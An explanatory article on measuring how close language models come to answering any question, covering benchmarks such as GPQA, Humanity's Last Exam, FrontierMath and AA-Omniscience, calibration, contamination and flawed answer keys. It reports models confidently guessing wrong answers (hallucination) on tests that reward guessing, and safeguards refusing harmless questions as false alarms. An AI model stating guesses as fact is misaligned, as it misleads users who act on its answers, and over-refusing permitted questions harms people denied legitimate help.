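# How close language models come to answering any question

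## What the ideal demands and how a language model answers

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, using statistical patterns learned from an enormous body of writing. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies offer such models as chat assistants, and people ask them about tax law, rashes, number theory and what to cook tonight. This use suggests an ideal system that would give a correct and usable answer to any question. No such system exists, and judging how close the best models come is harder than it might seem from the many published scores, because the ideal combines several demands and people hold models to different standards without noticing.

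The idea is much older than the computer. Descartes thought it inconceivable that a machine could reply fittingly to "whatever is said", and in 1950 Alan Turing proposed to replace the question of whether machines think with a test of humanlike conversation by text. *Language and Thought* (2025) discusses both. Descartes and Turing wanted a sign of a mind, whereas the ideal concerns only the answers. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, for which a large team had written replies in advance to anything a judge might ask. Philosophers mostly agree that Blockhead would not be intelligent, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), but it would meet the ideal if all its replies were correct. So one can measure how close today's models come to the ideal without settling whether they amount to artificial general intelligence.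 OpenAI's president Greg Brockman says he believes his company has reached that point, as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

### Four demands

The most obvious demand is breadth, because a question may come from any field and may be one the system's makers didn't prepare for. IBM's Watson beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but the psychologist Douglas Detterman objected that its designers had built that version specifically for the show. He wanted to see it take new tests written by other people, as *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) recounts.

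Broad coverage is easy without expert depth. An encyclopaedia covers nearly everything, but a cardiologist with a difficult patient needs the answer that another good cardiologist would give. The system must also give the same answer every time, however the question is worded, since most people ask once and act on what they get.

Even a system that is supposed to answer everything should sometimes say that a question has no known answer or rests on a false premise. Admitting ignorance matters even more for a real system, because a person who reads "I don't know" can look elsewhere. Researchers call such a response abstention. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

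In one small experiment, a model failed to meet both of the last two demands. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a freely downloadable model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

### Three standards of comparison

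"As good as a human expert" can mean very different things. OODA Loop's *On Jagged AGI* similarly notes that people agree general intelligence involves human-level tasks, but disagree about whether that means the level of an expert or an average person, and about how many tasks a system must master.

Suppose an exam covers fifty fields equally, and each human expert scores 90% in their own field and 10% in the other forty-nine, which averages 11.6%. A model that scores 60% in every field does far better than any of these experts on the whole exam, but worse than each of them in the field people would consult them about. So "the model outperforms human experts" is true when the model is compared with one person across all fields, and "human experts outperform the model" is true when it is compared with each expert in their own field.

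A panel with an expert from every field would score 90%. Matching the panel is far harder than matching one expert, which a model could do by being excellent at tax law and useless at everything else. Knowing everything is a higher standard still, because the panel cannot say what nobody has discovered or what a stranger had for breakfast in 1962. Some questions are beyond any machine, even in principle. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

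The panel seems the fairest yardstick for the ideal. It covers every subject, and its answers exist, so we can check a model's answers against them. Using a panel also helps us avoid judging a model as we would judge one person. Language models can do things that no single person can, as *Language and Thought* points out, but they also have limitations that people do not, so a single success or failure tells us less about a model's other abilities than it would about a person's.

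### Which questions, and how to mark them

Nobody can ask every question, so testers take a sample. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a marking rule, which researchers use to compare models. In effect a benchmark score is a weighted average,

$$\text{score} = \sum_q w(q)\, m(q),$$

where *w(q)* is the weight that the test gives to question *q* and *m(q)* is the mark for the model's answer. Someone has to choose both. If the weights follow what people ask on an ordinary Tuesday, spelling, recipes and minor ailments will dominate; if they follow difficulty, the score will mostly reflect research-level science. The same model can be close to the ideal on one weighting and far from it on the other.

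*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) points out that benchmarking assumes a stable set of tasks worth mastering, and argues that benchmarks of intelligence fail to predict which models people prefer or which do better at real work. That is a reason to look at several kinds of evidence, but benchmarks still have some value because they can show that a model fails easy questions under test conditions.

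Benchmarks can become less useful over time through saturation and contamination. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies this common problem systematically. Even when a chemistry benchmark is saturated, there may be plenty of harder chemistry questions that it doesn't include. Contamination occurs when test questions or answers appear in a model's training data. The model can then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out, so its score overstates how well it would do on new questions.

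The marking rule can matter as much as the sample. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 40, while the other guesses and gets 4 right and 36 wrong. If only correct answers count, the guesser wins 64 to 60. If each wrong answer also loses a point, the guesser falls to 28 and the cautious model stays at 60. Most well-known benchmarks use the first rule. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which subject experts wrote to reach the edge of human knowledge. Kalai and colleagues blame this convention for much of the hallucination that persists in finished models, since developers tune their models to do well on tests that don't penalize wrong guesses.

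Calibration is the match between the confidence a model assigns to its answers and how often those answers are correct. If a well-calibrated model puts 80% confidence on each of a hundred answers, about eighty of them will be correct. Such a model can still get many answers wrong, but users can tell from its confidence which ones to check.

### One question, step by step

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) includes a question that is useful for tracing how a model answers: which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club? The answer is Oasis.

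A language model's weights are the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. During training, a company runs the model over a huge collection of documents and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts each next piece of text a little better. The model stores the fact about Oasis, if at all, as a tendency to continue certain sentences in certain ways, not as an entry in a list. When someone asks the question, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, the software picks one, and the process repeats. The choice is usually partly random, which is one reason the same question can get different answers.

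A language model can store a fact in its weights and still fail to recall it. Calderon and colleagues tested for this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model, given the passage that led up to it, could finish the passage or answer a question about it in more than half of its gradable attempts. They counted a fact as known only if the model met the same threshold on each of four questions without the passage. Two of these questions followed the original direction (where did Oasis first play?) and two reversed it (who first played there?).

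GPT-5 and Gemini 3, among the strongest models in the study, had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer immediately. Recall was worst for little-known facts and reversed questions. Wikipedia is probably among the best-covered sources in any training set, so the stored share is likely lower for old equipment manuals or village history.

Some facts are so thinly represented that errors are close to inevitable at this stage. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound for base models, meaning models that have finished the initial training on text but have had no later tuning:

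$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here *err* is the rate at which the model generates false statements, and *err*<sub>iiv</sub> is its error rate when the researchers use the same model to sort valid statements from invalid ones. *V* and *E* are the sets of valid and erroneous statements, and *δ* measures miscalibration, which they argue is small after this training. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the fraction is tiny, and no pattern in the data helps the model work out a date it has not seen. The sorting error is therefore large, and so is the generation error. In a related result, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Not every possible model must make these errors, since one that always says "I don't know" makes none, and later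 training can teach a model to abstain.

Current models write intermediate reasoning text before the visible answer. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) describes how Google trained its models to spend extra computation on this text through reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward. The models can run through tens of thousands of steps before responding, and their accuracy on mathematics, coding and science tests rose as the team allowed more steps. Developers often offer this allowance as a setting called reasoning effort. For the Boardwalk question, a model might list British bands of the early 1990s until it reaches the right name. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly.

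Reasoning can also lead a model to a plausible name when it never stored the fact. Such educated guesses were less common in the study, and some were right, but Calderon and colleagues warn that relying on them may promote hallucination. Users have few ways to tell a recovered memory from a guess. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro hides its raw reasoning and shows a more general trace, according to *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*.

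Many systems can also search the web and run code. Search matters most for events after the knowledge cutoff, the date when the training data ends. The Gemini 2.5 models can issue a query while reasoning, read the results and search again to check them. Answering from fetched documents is called retrieval. It fails when the fetched page is wrong. If a fan site credits the Boardwalk gig to another band, the model may repeat the error and cite the site. Code gives exact arithmetic, but a program can run without errors and still give the wrong answer if the model misread the problem.

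A model can do good work on a question and still give a poor final answer because it leaves out key facts or misjudges the request. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model from November 2026, scored 14 points below its predecessor on a question-answering test in the testing company Artificial Analysis's coding index, where it was more likely to leave out key facts. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the newsletter writer thezvi complains that the larger GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but then struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's opinion, though he reports that most of the feedback he saw was also negative.

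Safeguards, which are filters or learned refusals, may withhold an answer or hand the question to another model at any point. A question about Oasis won't trigger them, but a question about a virus might. In most Claude applications, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, questions that trigger the biology safeguards go to the older Claude Opus 5, and those that trigger the cybersecurity safeguards go to Opus 4.8. The typical failure is a false alarm, in which a student with a harmless question gets the weaker model's answer. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than its predecessor, and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) repeats the figure as the company's claim.

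Withholding differs from abstention because the system may well be able to produce the answer. Anthropic offers the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5.2, to organisations that pass its checks. A frontier model (one of the most capable available at a given date) may therefore be able to answer questions that the public can't get it to answer.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successors

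Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. In the launch post, *Gemini 2.5*, Koray Kavukcuoglu, chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, presented it as the company's most intelligent model (Kavukcuoglu, 2025). It is a good fixed point for comparison because it already combined reasoning text, search and code in a single system. Its "mixture of experts" design uses only some parts of the network on any given piece of text, so the model can be large without every answer being slow and expensive. It accepts text, images, audio and video, and takes in up to about a million tokens (word fragments) at once, enough for the whole of *Moby-Dick*. Its training data ends in January 2025.

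The leading models of early December 2026 are newer and stronger. Google announced its own successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026). A group of cybersecurity defenders got access first, according to Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026), and general release followed on 10 November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects. Astra's cutoff is 18 May 2026, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. Users cannot switch off reasoning in either Fable 5.2 or Astra. Both still take about a million tokens at once, so the amount they can read has not improved since Gemini 2.5 Pro.

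Which of the three is best depends on the measure. Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into one index, and on 17 November Fable 5.2 led it, ahead of Astra and then Carbon. On Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, Carbon ranked first and Fable 5.2 eighth in the week to 29 November, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The gap in votes is smaller than the ranks suggest, since by the usual Elo formula, also used to rate chess players, voters would prefer Carbon's answer to Fable's about 54 times in 100.

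## Examinations with known answers

Most published comparisons of language models use exams with an answer key. Programs can put thousands of questions to a model overnight and mark the replies, at a tiny fraction of the cost of expert examiners. This works only for closed-ended questions, which have one short answer that a marker can call right or wrong.

The best-known early example is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2020. It contains about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 44% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) notes that the leading models were scoring above 90% by early 2025, and MMLU was no longer useful for comparing them.

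In 2023 David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a harder exam of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, meant to be too hard for a clever person to answer with a search engine. People who had or were finishing a PhD in the relevant field scored 65%, while skilled people from other fields scored 34% even with web access. GPT-4 scored 39%. In 2025, when OpenAI introduced a newer set of science questions called FrontierScience, it reported that GPT-5.2 scored 92% on GPQA and put the expert baseline at 70%. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*.

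Luck flatters the weaker scores. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score on four-option questions is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}.$$

Under that simple assumption, GPT-4, which scored 39%, knew about 19% of the answers; the experts, who scored 65%, knew about 53%; and Astra, which scored 96.3%, knew about 95%.

Passing 65% or 70% is also a lower bar than it sounds. Rein and colleagues' experts would have reached 74% without the mistakes they recognised afterwards, and a panel with several unhurried specialists in each field would presumably do better still. GPQA can no longer show how models compare with such a panel. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of Google's lighter models, scores 95.3%, and the one-point difference between it and Astra amounts to two questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index on 4 September because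 the test had saturated.

### How Humanity's Last Exam was built

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, wanted an exam that would last longer, so they created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Phan and colleagues described it in early 2025. A later version of their paper, credited to both organisations and the question writers, appeared in *Nature* as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

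Nearly 1,000 people wrote the questions, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, plus co-authorship of the paper for anyone with an accepted question. Each question needed a single answer that specialists accept, a written solution, and wording that made the answer hard to look up. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone.

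Software then tested each question on the leading models of late 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It added two variants of o1 if the question had no image. One correct reply disqualified a question with an exact answer. A multiple-choice question could still pass after one correct reply, since the model might have guessed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed.

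Reviewers with graduate degrees scored these questions and sent comments to the people who wrote them, which left 6,000 candidates. The organisers and a smaller group of trusted reviewers made the final choice. Reviewers did not have to check an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers published 2,700 questions and kept another set private. After publication, they ran a bounty scheme for reported errors, recruited students to solve a sample in full, and removed questions whose answers were easy to find on the web. The exam settled at 2,500 questions on 3 April 2025, according to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*.

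Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, biology and medicine 11%, computer science 10%, physics and the humanities 9% each, chemistry 7% and engineering 4%, with the rest in a mixed category. About 14% of the questions include an image. The reviewers' instructions ruled out questions that asked for proofs or explanations, depended on personal interpretation, or concerned what is ethical. A model with a perfect score would therefore still be untested on much of what people ask an assistant. Phan and colleagues accept this limit and say that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own.

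### Why the first scores were so low

At launch GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The organisers had used these same four models to screen the questions and had thrown out nearly everything the models could answer, so the scores don't measure the share of expert knowledge that the models had. The *Nature* paper acknowledges that the low scores are "partially by design".

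The scores were above zero because of guessing and because models' answers vary from one attempt to the next. Multiple-choice questions with at least five options make up 24% of the exam, so a program that picked options at random and left everything else blank would score up to about 5% overall, which is more than GPT-4o scored. The organisers warn against treating small changes in scores near zero as progress.

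The same selection makes the later rise in scores hard to interpret. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, can each answer 800 questions out of 1,000. If an examiner removes the 800 that A can answer, A scores 0% on the remaining 200. B also scores 0% if it fails on exactly the same questions, but if its failures are unrelated to A's, it answers 160 of the 200 and scores 80%. A reader who saw only the scores of 0% and 80% would think B was a huge advance over A.

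Real models make similar mistakes, so the effect on HLE is much smaller than in the extreme case. Grok 2 and DeepSeek-R1 had no part in the selection, yet Grok 2 scored only 3.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% on the questions without images. The questions were evidently hard for that whole generation of models. But o3-mini, a small OpenAI model that also had no part in the selection, scored 13.4% on the questions without images, compared with 7.8% for o1. Some of that difference may be because questions were included only if o1 failed them.

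The rise from o1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro is partly an artefact, because the organisers used o1 to pick the questions. The rise from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the models of 2026 avoids this problem, because the organisers used none of these models to pick the questions, although the later models had more opportunity to see the published answers in training.

### Scores from o1 to late 2026

Gemini 2.5 Pro has two published scores on *Humanity's Last Exam*. Google's launch post gave 18.8%, which matches the top result of 18.81% on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, the leaderboard for the early set of 2,700 questions. The *Nature* paper gives 21.6% on the final set of 2,500. The margins of error just overlap, so the two scores are broadly consistent.

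In August 2025, GPT-5 had the top score on the full exam, 25.3%, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of that year, but on the full set without tools it took longer. On 1 May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 46.4% and GPT-5.4 Pro had 44.3%, according to Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam*, which takes its numbers from Scale AI. The top score on Scale Labs' leaderboard has since reached 54.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a recent addition, has 46.1%.

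Artificial Analysis runs only the 2,158 questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* that have no images. On these, Claude Fable 5 scores 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 scores 54.9%. Fable 5's score comes from two models, since the older Opus 4.8 took over when Fable's safeguards were triggered. Artificial Analysis had earlier reported about 53% for Fable 5. The difference may be due to a change in August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) made its grading more robust, which raised scores slightly across the tests it updated.

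| Questions | Model | Correct | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | o1 | 8.0% | *Nature* paper |
| Full set | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | *Nature* paper |
| Full set | GPT-5 | 25.3% | *Nature* paper |
| Full set | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | Wikiwand |
| Full set | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46.1% | Scale Labs |
| Text only | o1 | 7.8% | Phan and colleagues |
| Text only | o3-mini | 13.4% | Phan and colleagues |
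| Text only | Claude Opus 5 | 54.9% | Artificial Analysis |
| Text only | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% | Artificial Analysis |

All of these scores are without web search. Developers also publish scores with search and code, which tend to be higher but measure a different ability, how well a model can find things out. HLE's questions and answers are on the web, so a model searching for a paper on hummingbird anatomy might find the exam question and its answer.

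HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, half mainly requiring reasoning and half mainly requiring knowledge, which models answer without tools. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives it a tenth of the weight in the company's current index and lists the original HLE as a legacy test. Because the mix of questions has changed, HLE-Diamond scores are not directly comparable with the older HLE scores.

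An overall score can hide large differences between fields. Phan and colleagues broke the launch results down by subject, here for three reasoning models on the text questions:

| Field | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.4% | 9.1% | 18.6% |
| Physics | 6.9% | 5.4% | 15.3% |
| Biology and medicine | 8.1% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| Chemistry | 10.0% | 5.0% | 9.0% |
| Computer science and AI | 8.4% | 7.5% | 8.4% |
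| Humanities | 8.8% | 10.4% | 5.2% |
| Engineering | 4.8% | 14.5% | 6.5% |
| Other | 8.0% | 7.4% | 6.9% |

o3-mini is far ahead of o1 in mathematics and physics and behind it in the humanities. Its overall lead of 5.6 points owes much to the weight of mathematics in the exam. If all eight fields counted equally, o3-mini would average 10.0% and o1 7.8%, and the lead would shrink to about two points. DeepSeek-R1's success in engineering should impress nobody: the percentages in that row fit a set of about 62 questions, of which R1 got nine right.

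The *Nature* paper sorted the replies of six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, by length and found that accuracy rose steadily with each doubling until about 16,000 tokens and then fell. The organisers conclude that allowing more reasoning text is not always better. They may be right, but the fall in accuracy doesn't show that stopping earlier would have helped, because models write most when they are stuck, so the longest replies probably belong to the hardest questions.

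### Confidence in wrong answers

HLE also asks each model how sure it is, from 0% to 100%. A program groups the answers by stated confidence and computes

$$\text{calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b)^2},$$

where *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of answers in group *b*, *N* is the total, and *acc<sub>b</sub>* and *conf<sub>b</sub>* are the group's accuracy and average stated confidence. Zero is perfect. o1 had an error of 83 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro 72 and GPT-5 50.

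A model would have a calibration error of 72 if its stated confidence were 94% for every answer and only 22% of its answers were right. Its confidence would not help a reader choose which answers to check.

On Scale Labs' leaderboard, the model with 54.8% accuracy has a calibration error of 39, much lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The improvement could come entirely from knowing more answers, with no gain in recognising the questions it cannot answer, because a model that still claimed 94% confidence on every question while getting 55% right would also have an error of 39. The runner-up's result is more encouraging. It has 46.5% accuracy and an error of only 20, which it could not have achieved with an average stated confidence much above 67%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has almost the same accuracy but an error of 51. Models with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how far a user can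 trust their stated confidence.

HLE's ranking ignores this difference, whereas AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, counts wrong answers against a model.

### Wrong answers in the key

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, published an estimate that about 29% of the answers to HLE's chemistry and biology questions conflicted with published research. One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The listed answer was oganesson, but physicists had made only a few atoms of it, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably not a gas and hardly counts as part of the Earth.

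HLE's organisers, Phan and colleagues, responded with their own review and reported that experts disagreed with the answer key on about 18% of a biology, chemistry and health subset. The figure would have been 25%, close to what FutureHouse found, if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question. The organisers argue for the lower number because reviewers sometimes missed a decades-old paper that settled the matter, and because some answers come from a contributor's own laboratory work. That is a fair defence of individual questions, but it also means that outsiders cannot check some of the answers. After two rounds of auditing 300 questions each, the organisers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public exam.

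The way the organisers chose the questions made such errors likely. When a model answers a question correctly but the key is wrong, the software records a failure and keeps the question. Suppose that 1,000 people submit one question each, that 40 of the keys are wrong, and that the models can answer 85% of the 960 sound questions. The check removes 816 sound questions, leaving 144 sound ones and all 40 with wrong keys. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 4% to 22% before any reviewer sees them. These numbers are invented, but the 18% of questions kept is close to HLE's actual rate of about 19%. Reviewers could skip any check that took longer than five minutes, so they were unlikely to catch all of the wrong keys.

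A bad key lowers the highest score that an honest model can reach. If *f* is the share of faulty answers, *a* the model's accuracy on sound questions, and *g* how often it happens to match a faulty answer, then

$$\text{score} = (1-f)\,a + f\,g.$$

A model that knew everything would have *a* = 1 and *g* = 0, so its score would be 1 − *f*. If all the disputed answers were wrong, *f* would be 15.4% and the ceiling 84.6%. A measured score of 54.8% would then correspond to about 65% on the sound questions. The true ceiling may be higher, because some disputed answers may be right, or lower, if the reviewers accepted some wrong ones.

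The HLE-Verified project (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Its checkers accepted 641 unchanged, revised 1,170 and left 689 as uncertain. The revisions covered question wording as well as answers, so they don't show that nearly half the answer keys were wrong. Seven leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected exam. The formula gives a similar result. With a 15.4% error rate, a model that scored 40% on the original would score about 47% on a clean version.

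Scale Labs says the original exam has a "noise ceiling" and offers researchers HLE-Rolling, a regularly corrected version, with a new edition released on 17 September 2026. Researchers who switch will get scores less affected by errors, but they won't be able to compare them with the old ones because the new edition also replaces some easy questions with harder ones.

### Leaked answers

Contamination can raise scores even as errors in the answer key lower them. Every model released after early 2025 may have been trained on HLE's questions and answers, so the *Nature* paper lists these models separately. The organisers kept some questions private to check for contamination. If a model scored 55% on the public questions and 40% on equally difficult private ones, about 15 points of its public score would probably come from memorisation.

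Scale Labs reports no results on the private set, so readers cannot compare public and private scores. Some of the private questions have also gone into the September edition of HLE-Rolling. Without a published comparison of the two sets, contamination may account for an unknown part of a score of about 55%. Artificial Analysis is giving private tests more weight in its index to prevent gaming, but HLE-Diamond is public.

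Errors in the answer key can also help detect contamination. A model that has memorised the exam would answer "oganesson", which a model that has worked out the chemistry has little reason to do. If the audits are roughly right, scores well above 85% on the original HLE would therefore suggest contamination.

### What people would score

Many articles about HLE state that human experts score about 90%, but neither version of the paper reports giving people the exam and marking their answers. Students and experts worked through samples to find mistakes in the answer key. The 90% figure may come from MMLU, whose creators estimated expert accuracy at 89.8%, or from a loose idea of how well experts should do in their own fields. It looks doubtful for the biology, chemistry and health subset, where at least one reviewer disputed the answer key on a quarter of the questions.

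In one sense a human score is easy to state. Each question's author knows the answer in the key, so the thousand or so authors together would score close to 100%, faulty answers included. In another sense it is very low, as with the fifty-field exam described earlier. On an exam with 100 equally weighted subjects, an expert who scores 90% in one and 5% in each of the others would average only

$$\frac{90 + 99 \times 5}{100} = 5.85\%.$$

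A model at 60% has about ten times this total, which shows great breadth. It doesn't show how many specialists the model would beat in their own subjects, because very different models can have the same average. A model with 60% in every subject would lose to all 100 specialists, while one with 100% in 60 subjects and 0% in the other 40 would beat 60 of them. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the model's score with a specialist's on the same questions in each subject, but no specialist scores exist for HLE.

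HLE's real weights would also favour some people over others. Someone who could answer 90% of its mathematics questions and 5% of the rest would get about 40%, more than Claude Opus 4.7 scored in May 2026. Probably no such mathematician exists, because the questions cover many specialised branches, but the example shows how much a single "human score" would depend on whom the organisers invited.

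### FrontierMath Tier 4

Even a test that starts near zero for good reasons may not last. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, publishes FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems with definite answers. Tier 4 is its hardest part, at the level of research. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%, as QbitAI (2026) recounts in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

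Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% on FrontierMath's hardest tier in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-5.5 then reached about 75% and Fable 5 88%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated after fourteen months.

The earliest and latest scores in that climb are not strictly comparable, because the later ones are for a corrected edition with 43 Tier 4 problems, which Epoch issued in June 2026. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the overhaul dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. These corrections alone could not have produced the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been unanswerable, a perfect solver would still have scored 58%, and the models of 2025 scored far below that.

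The leading scores on HLE rose more slowly over the same period and remain far below its estimated ceiling. This may be partly because the two exams require different things. A mathematical problem usually contains everything a solver needs except known theorems, so a model can reach the answer by reasoning longer and better. Developers can also train models on mathematics by rewarding correct answers, since software can check them. HLE includes many mathematical problems, but it also includes questions that depend on specific facts, such as the one about the hummingbird's tail. A model that has never encountered the relevant anatomy cannot work out the number of tendons by reasoning.

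## Tests of factual recall that penalise guessing

A model that lacks a fact and cannot work it out should answer "I don't know", but on Humanity's Last Exam that answer scores no better than a wrong one.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a recall test from Artificial Analysis with 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Models answer from memory, without documents or web search. A right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and abstaining scores zero.

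An automated system running on GPT-5 wrote questions from facts in official documentation and other authoritative sources. It reworded or discarded ambiguous ones, and it tested the questions on several companies' models to keep the set hard. One sample question asks which Arkansas county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 case. The answer is Faulkner County.

An Arkansas property lawyer probably wouldn't know that either, but could look it up. Jackson and colleagues report no human scores, and a panel of experts working without references might do badly, so the gap between a model's score and 100% doesn't show how it compares with such a panel. The test measures how much a model can supply unaided, and how often it makes something up when it can't. Nearly all of this concerns the English-speaking world, since the questions are in English and many of the sources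 are American or British.

### Accuracy, hallucination rate and index

Each model receives an instruction to give only the answer, and to admit it if it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then marks the reply. For the heating value of coal coke, the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement of uncertainty counts as an abstention. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and abstaining replies, the three measures are

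$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}, \qquad \text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all its answers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 53% and a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Out of every 100 questions, it therefore got about 53 right, answered about 41 wrong (88% of the other 47), and declined or gave partly right answers to about 6. That makes its index 53 − 41, or about 12. The published index is 13, and rounding could explain the difference if the accuracy was nearer 53.5% and the hallucination rate nearer 87.5%.

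With *A* for accuracy and *H* for hallucination rate, both as fractions, the same calculation gives

$$\text{index} = 100\,[A - H(1-A)].$$

A model's index is positive only if its hallucination rate, *H*, is below *A*/(1 − *A*), where *A* is its accuracy. xAI's Grok 4 had an accuracy of 39%, which puts that limit at 64%. Its hallucination rate was also 64%, and its index was barely above zero. Only three of the 36 models at launch scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have ranked fourth.

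The marking is strict about detail. For example, under the marking instructions, giving a software library's version as "1.5" instead of "1.5.0" is incorrect. The test therefore counts some answers as hallucinations when they are only incomplete.

### Results from Gemini 2.5 Pro to late 2026

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same 88% hallucination rate as Gemini 3 Pro. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), it ranked third for accuracy when the benchmark launched, between Claude Opus 4.1 at 36% and the leaders at 39%. Its index must therefore have been between −20 and −15. The table shows this estimate and other results as replies per 100 questions. For most models, the sources give two of the three measures, and the rest is calculated from the formula.

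| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 | 36–39 | 54–56 | 7–8 | 88% | −20 to −15 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 1.0 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.0 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 53 | 41 | 6 | 88% | 13 |
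| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 1.0 | 61 | 21 | 17 | 55% | 40 |
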